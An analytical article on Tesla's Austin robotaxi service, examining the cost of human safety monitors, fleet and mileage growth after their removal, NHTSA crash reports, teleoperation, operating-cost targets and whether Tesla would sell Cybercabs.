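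## Was the safety monitor only a temporary cost?

The safety monitor was only a temporary cost in Austin. Tesla carried passengers with monitors aboard for a little over 13 months, from June 2025 to early August 2026, and then expanded much faster without them. But when Black made his argument at the end of June, nobody outside Tesla could tell when the last monitors would leave. Tesla was also still paying safety drivers in the Bay Area in September.

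### The case for ignoring the monitors

Tesla's defenders can argue that monitors are a development expense. An airline wouldn't estimate the cost of a flight from the salaries of the manufacturer's test pilots. They can also argue that counting Tesla's monitors is unfair because the earlier comparison of running costs left out Waymo's test drivers. On this view, the cost of running a monitored Tesla in 2026 is a poor guide to the cost of running a Tesla robotaxi in 2030.

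In hindsight, the Austin figures support treating the monitor as a temporary cost. Counts of the Austin fleet during the monitored period ranged from 10 to 32 cars. If an average of 25 cars carried monitors, at about $182,500 a year each, Tesla spent roughly $5 million on them before the monitored rides ended. At the rate Tesla reached in October 2026, its cars would drive 29 million miles in a year. Spread over those miles, the $5 million comes to 18 cents a mile, and that figure falls as the cars drive more miles. A monitor in every car would have added $2.08 to each of those miles.

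### What monitors would cost a larger fleet

The comparison with test pilots fails as the fleet grows. Tesla needs nearly three more full-time monitors for every monitored car it adds, while an aircraft manufacturer needs about the same number of test pilots whether it sells ten planes or a thousand.

| Number of monitored cars | Where the number comes from | Monitors' cost per year |
|---|---|---|
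| 12 | Upper estimate for Austin in June 2026 | $2.2 million |
| 500 | Musk's October 2025 forecast for greater Austin by the end of that year | $91 million |
| 1,300 | Tesla's whole fleet in December 2026 | $237 million |
| 3,500 | Waymo's fleet in Black's July figures | $639 million |
| 1,000,000 | A target in Musk's pay package | $182.5 billion |

In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Kothari cites Robotaxi Tracker's count of more than 1,300 cars. Tesla would have needed about 3,800 full-time employees to put a monitor in each car, nearly all of them hired and trained since the summer.

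Tesla could have afforded the monitors' wages. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $28.05 billion and its operating income fell 56% from a year earlier (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*). Operating income was $718 million (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). Three months of monitors for 1,300 cars would have cost $59 million, or about 8% of that income and about 2% of the $2.76 billion Tesla spent on research and development during the quarter. With a fleet of this size, Tesla could still have treated the monitors as a development expense.

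Fares would not have covered the cost of the monitors, though. If each of the 1,300 cars gave 20 rides a day, as many as a Waymo, at $10 each, the fleet would take in about $95 million a year, far less than the $237 million its monitors would cost. Tesla could have absorbed that loss for a while to collect data, but each extra car would have added to it. With a million cars, the monitors would have cost more than Tesla's entire annual revenue of roughly $112 billion.

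Tesla never ran a monitored fleet anywhere near that size in Austin. It kept its fleet to dozens of cars until it could do without monitors, so their cost probably hurt Tesla more by discouraging growth than through the wages it paid.

### Why the end date was in doubt

Tesla had been predicting since the service's first weeks that it would stop using safety monitors. By October 2025, Musk had cut his forecast for the service's reach that year from half of all Americans to between 8 and 10 cities, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's conference call will disappoint the market* (2025). He expected to remove safety drivers from parts of Austin by the end of the year.

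If the forecast for Austin meant the first few cars, it was off by only three weeks. But Tesla then took more than six months to remove the rest of the monitors. In June 2026, an investor could see that Tesla could run a handful of cars without monitors, but had little basis for guessing when it would run hundreds that way.

The July earnings call did not settle the matter. An analyst from Wells Fargo asked why Tesla kept adding cities when it had only dozens of cars, instead of putting far more of them into one or two places. In the transcript, Tesla (2026), three executives gave different answers:

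- Elluswamy said that Tesla wanted to prove its software worked in many cities without much extra effort in each. He preferred to count miles, because robotaxis drive almost continuously and a few of them can cover a long distance.
- Finance chief Taneja said Tesla wanted to solve operational problems as well as software ones before it expanded the fleet.
- Vehicle engineering chief Lars Moravy pointed to regulation, which differs by city and state.

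Musk had already told another analyst that reliability was the only real constraint. He said Tesla would ideally be 99.999999% reliable, or one failure in 100 million. He didn't say whether he meant miles, rides or something else. Black's test from late 2025 allowed one critical disengagement in 10,000 miles. Musk also warned that injuring even one person would make headlines worldwide and that regulators would "immediately clamp down".

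The executives were far more optimistic about growth. Musk said miles driven were increasing by more than 10% a week, and Taneja expected the fleet to expand faster as the year went on. None of them committed Tesla to a number of cars by a particular date.

Tesla's shares fell 14.5% the next day, which Black called their worst drop since March 2025. Benzinga reported that earlier that week he had accused Tesla's leaders of overpromising and said Musk needed to "shore up credibility" on autonomy.

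Management's caution, which Black blamed for the fall in Tesla's shares, was probably only part of the reason. Tesla's operating margin had dropped to 1.4% in the second quarter, and its earnings per share missed analysts' forecasts by 20 cents, according to Lambert. Tesla had also spent more cash than it brought in. Results like those could have pushed the shares down even if Taneja had promised a faster robotaxi rollout. The fall is consistent with investors doubting Tesla's timetable, but it can't show how much those doubts mattered.

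Taneja's caution was about the size of the fleet, and Tesla stopped monitored rides in Austin about two weeks later. With its software at the time, Tesla could either run many cars with monitors at a loss or run a few without them and grow slowly. In July it was choosing the small fleet without monitors.

### How quickly Tesla grew without monitors

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put the Cybercab into service in Austin and announced that its robotaxis had passed one million unsupervised miles. In the previous update, six weeks earlier, Elluswamy had given a total of 380,000 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). By the September announcement, most of Tesla's service outside the Bay Area ran without monitors, according to James (2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

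Later announcements used several different measures:

| Date (2026) | Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | 1 million miles | All unsupervised robotaxi miles to date, with no breakdown by city |
| 30 September | Nearly 2 million miles | The same running total, which 苏 gives in kilometres |
| Week to 18 October | 438,000 miles | One week's miles without a monitor, in Austin only |
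| Tesla's best week, reported 27 October | 558,000 miles | One week's miles without a monitor, in all cities |
| 2 December | 10 million miles | "Autonomous" miles to date, possibly including supervised rides and testing |
| 2 December | More than 1,300 cars | Robotaxi Tracker's count of the fleet, including Cybercabs |

In its best week, Tesla drove more miles without monitors than it had in the six months before the July call. The totals for July, September and October imply that weekly mileage was growing by roughly 20% a week, about twice the minimum Musk had described. Tesla could not have hired monitors nearly as fast as its Cybercab fleet in Austin was growing. Musk said in October that the fleet had grown tenfold in about a month, though he didn't give the starting number.

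Tesla's shares closed at $386.47 on 21 October, the day the company published its third-quarter results. That was 21% above their price after the July fall and slightly above their price before it. Investors had regained some confidence or found other reasons to buy.

#### Did Tesla overtake Waymo in Austin?

In October, X user Jason Scharf posted a chart showing Tesla ahead of Waymo in Austin and suggested that the battle for the city "might already be over". Musk replied that it "was never a real contest". The chart showed Tesla driving 438,000 miles in the week to 18 October, compared with 406,000 a week for Waymo.

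The numbers are sound, but they cover different periods. As Lambert pointed out, Tesla's figure is for a single week, up 30% on the week before, and Waymo's is an average for April to June. The chart takes Tesla's mileage from the company's weekly safety report, while Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Hubbard found that Waymo's mileage in California grew 18% between the second and third quarters. If it grew as much in Austin, Waymo was driving about 479,000 miles a week there, still more than Tesla. At the rate it was growing, Tesla would have caught up in another week or two.

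Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter, seven times as many as Tesla in its best week. Waymo drove more miles in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla drove in all its cities combined. Austin accounted for about four-fifths of Tesla's unsupervised driving and about a tenth of Waymo's.

#### What do the 10 million miles include?

Tesla announced on 2 December that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari found it unclear whether the total included supervised rides or the testing Tesla did before the service opened.

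Judging by the earlier figures, the 10 million miles Tesla had driven by 2 December could all have been unsupervised. It had driven about 3.2 million unsupervised miles by 18 October, if the weeks before that date followed the same trend. To reach 10 million from unsupervised driving alone, its weekly mileage would have needed to keep growing by about 17% a week. It would then have been driving around 1.5 million miles a week, or 165 miles a day for each of its 1,300 cars, close to the 159 estimated for Waymo.

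But the announcement is also consistent with much slower growth. Tesla had reported 2.4 million paid miles by the end of June, most of them supervised. If it counted the supervised miles as autonomous, growth of 7% or 8% a week since October would have been enough. Tesla's weekly reports would be better evidence of its progress than the round number.

#### The Bay Area

Tesla's monitors have lasted longer in California. James writes that the state's permits still require one in every Bay Area car. That is true of Tesla's permit, but Waymo carries passengers there with no driver. Tesla would have to go through California's testing stages before it could do the same. Twenty cars each driving 120 miles a day could cover the 50,000 miles required with a safety driver in three weeks, so distance is not much of an obstacle, but Tesla would have to give up fares during testing.

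Tesla has no known date for when it will stop paying monitors in those cars. Kothari's count of 1,300 comes from the tracker's list for all cities, so Tesla is presumably already paying part of the $237 million.

### Crashes after the monitors left

A run of serious crashes could have forced Tesla to bring the monitors back. By November 2026, Tesla had reported 43 robotaxi crashes to NHTSA since July 2025, according to Motorhead, whose author is a persistent critic of the company. Nineteen happened with a monitor in the front seat, and two of those caused injuries. The other 24 involved driverless cars, with three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. One of the August and September crashes put someone in hospital.

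Motorhead calls this a surge and argues that the robotaxis were becoming less safe. But Tesla's robotaxis were also driving much further each month. The mileage below is estimated from the company's announcements.

| Period (2026) | Driverless crashes | Approximate unsupervised miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January to 31 July | 9 | 450,000 | 50,000 |
| August | 9 | 500,000 | 56,000 |
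| September | 6 | 1,050,000 | 175,000 |
| Whole period | 24 | 2,000,000 | 83,000 |

The crash rate hardly changed in August and fell by about two-thirds in September. At August's rate, Tesla would have had about 19 crashes in September instead of six, and that difference is too large to be chance. The software may have improved. Some of September's crashes may also have been missing from the data, since NHTSA has been auditing Tesla for filing reports months late.

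Over the whole period, the driverless cars had one crash per 83,000 miles, compared with about one per 57,000 for the monitored cars. There were so few crashes that the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% range for the driverless cars runs from one crash per 56,000 miles to one per 130,000. The two mileage figures also cover slightly different kinds of driving. Still, there is no sign in the data that the cars crashed more often without monitors. The driverless cars crashed more than twice as often as human drivers, who have one crash per 200,000 miles by the estimate that includes unreported crashes.

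Musk's warning about injuries turned out to be too pessimistic. Someone went to hospital after a driverless crash, but Tesla kept adding cars and cities. The reports don't establish that the software was to blame, and regulators might react differently if it clearly were.

#### People driving from a distance

Some of the human driving moved from the car to remote operators. A teleoperator was driving in five of the 43 crashes, and three of those five came after Tesla's first unmonitored rides in January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue before the teleoperator took over, and the report on the fifth gives no reason for the takeover. Motorhead found no case of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox.

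Waymo says it has never used remote driving, so its record could hardly include such a crash. The five crashes do show that Tesla's cars sometimes got stuck and needed a person to drive them out. Each rescue takes up a teleoperator's time, so frequent rescues would restore part of the labour cost that Tesla saved by removing monitors.

Tesla has not made it easy to find out how often remote operators step in. In two of the five crash reports, it did not list a remote operator in the driver field and mentioned the operator's involvement only in the written description. The reports also don't cover rescues that went well.

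#### Could Tesla put the monitors back?

Tesla could put monitors back in its Model Ys within days if it had the staff. Adding them to Cybercabs would be much harder, because the car has no driving controls and a monitor would take one of its two seats. Tesla therefore becomes more committed to running without monitors as it relies more on Cybercabs.

The Cybercab has its own regulatory risk, which safety monitors would not solve. NHTSA reportedly sent Tesla 21 requests about how the company had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, and gave it until 30 October to answer. An unfavourable finding could keep Cybercabs off the road.

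### What Tesla has disclosed about costs

Tesla has not published robotaxi revenue or profit. It reports the service as part of a division that also includes Supercharging, insurance, used cars and repairs. That division's margin rose from 14.1% in the second quarter to a record 15.9% in the third, which Taneja credited to Supercharging, insurance and other businesses, according to 财联社's *特斯拉财报会* (2026), a translated account of the October call.

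The robotaxi service is too small to have had much effect on the division's margin. Tesla drove roughly 1.75 million unsupervised miles between July and September. If passengers paid for 60% of them at $2 a mile, fares came to about $2.1 million, less than 0.01% of Tesla's revenue for the quarter. The service could have lost several times that amount without visibly changing the margin.

On the same call, Tesla gave a target of 30 cents a mile for operating costs and said it expected robotaxis to make a considerable profit in 2027. The target is too low to cover a monitor's wages. At an average of 15 miles an hour, 30 cents a mile is $4.50 an hour for all operating costs, including electricity, repairs, cleaning, insurance and remote staff.

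Without a monitor, 30 cents a mile is believable. Live in the Future's estimates for a Model Y add up to 21 cents before any remote staff, and remote assistance at Waymo's estimated cost would bring the total to 30. To stay within that total, Tesla would need one remote worker for about every 23 cars. Tesla hasn't said how close it is to that ratio, and the estimates leave out depots, separate cleaning costs and recovery of stranded cars.

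A considerable profit in 2027 would take a much larger fleet. Schock's example of a Cybercab fare, $7.77 for 6.5 miles, is about $1.20 a paid mile, or 72 cents for each mile driven if 60% of miles are paid. Subtracting 30 cents for operating costs and 7 cents for the car leaves a profit of 35 cents per mile driven. To make $100 million a year at that margin, Tesla would have to drive about 5.5 million miles a week, ten times its best week in October and more than Waymo drove in the spring. At the higher Model Y fare, about 2.4 million miles a week would be enough. Tesla could possibly reach either weekly mileage in 2027 if growth stays anywhere near its autumn rate, but $100 million is only about a seventh of its operating income in one weak quarter.

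### Would Tesla sell a profitable Cybercab?

At the Cybercab launch on 3 September, Tesla began asking businesses whether they wanted to buy their own fleets. The buyer would pay for the cars, run them on Tesla's network and split the revenue with Tesla.

In *If a Tesla Cybercab fleet were profitable, Tesla wouldn't sell you one*, Lambert (2026) took Tesla's offer to sell Cybercabs as evidence that the cars would lose money, arguing that Tesla would keep them all if a fleet were profitable. He recalled Musk's 2019 promise that owners could make as much as $30,000 a year in gross profit from a car on Tesla's network, which no owner has been able to do. MisterGreen, a Dutch leasing company, bought more than 4,000 Teslas, expecting them to hold their value and eventually earn robotaxi income. It went bankrupt after Tesla cut its new-car prices and used Teslas lost value quickly.

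Tesla's own target makes the argument look stronger at first. With operating costs of 30 cents a mile and the Cybercab fare above, a car that drove 165 miles a day would earn about $25,000 a year before the cost of the vehicle. It would pay back its $30,000 price in about 14 months, and few companies would willingly give up an investment that good.

But manufacturers often sell equipment that makes money for its buyers. Truck makers sell trucks to haulage companies, which find the customers and carry the risk of a bad year. Pony.ai and WeRide also sell robotaxis to partners abroad, though they report that their own cars break even in some Chinese cities. A seller may want cash sooner, or a buyer may already have the depots and staff to run a fleet. Tesla could also keep some of the profit by taking a share of the fares from every car it sold.

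For now, a need for cash is a weak explanation for selling Cybercabs to outside buyers. Tesla had more than $45 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its Texas factory can build 125,000 Cybercabs a year, worth $3.75 billion at $30,000 each, and Tesla planned to invest about $20 billion in 2026. It could therefore afford to keep every car it builds for some years. A fleet of a million would tie up about $30 billion, and outside buyers would then be more useful.

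By October, Tesla seemed less eager to sell. Moravy said it was trying to get Cybercabs "to customers by the end of this year", starting with small numbers, and that every car built in Texas so far was going to Tesla's own fleet. Musk added that Tesla would own most Cybercabs. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) found this hard to reconcile with the search for fleet buyers. By Lambert's reasoning, keeping most of the cars is evidence that Tesla expects them to make money, but it is weak evidence because Tesla would also keep them if it had few buyers or wanted to watch a new vehicle closely.

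Early customers may have to wait before they can earn anything. Elluswamy expected the first customer-owned cars to join the robotaxi network around the second quarter of 2027, once Tesla had connected them to its system for managing the fleet and the areas where it can drive. Someone who took delivery in December 2026 could therefore have a car they couldn't use for several months, because it has no steering wheel. Even then, Tesla would control the software and the network through which the car found passengers, and it could keep adding its own Cybercabs to the same streets, so a Cybercab could be a poor investment for a customer even if it was profitable for Tesla.
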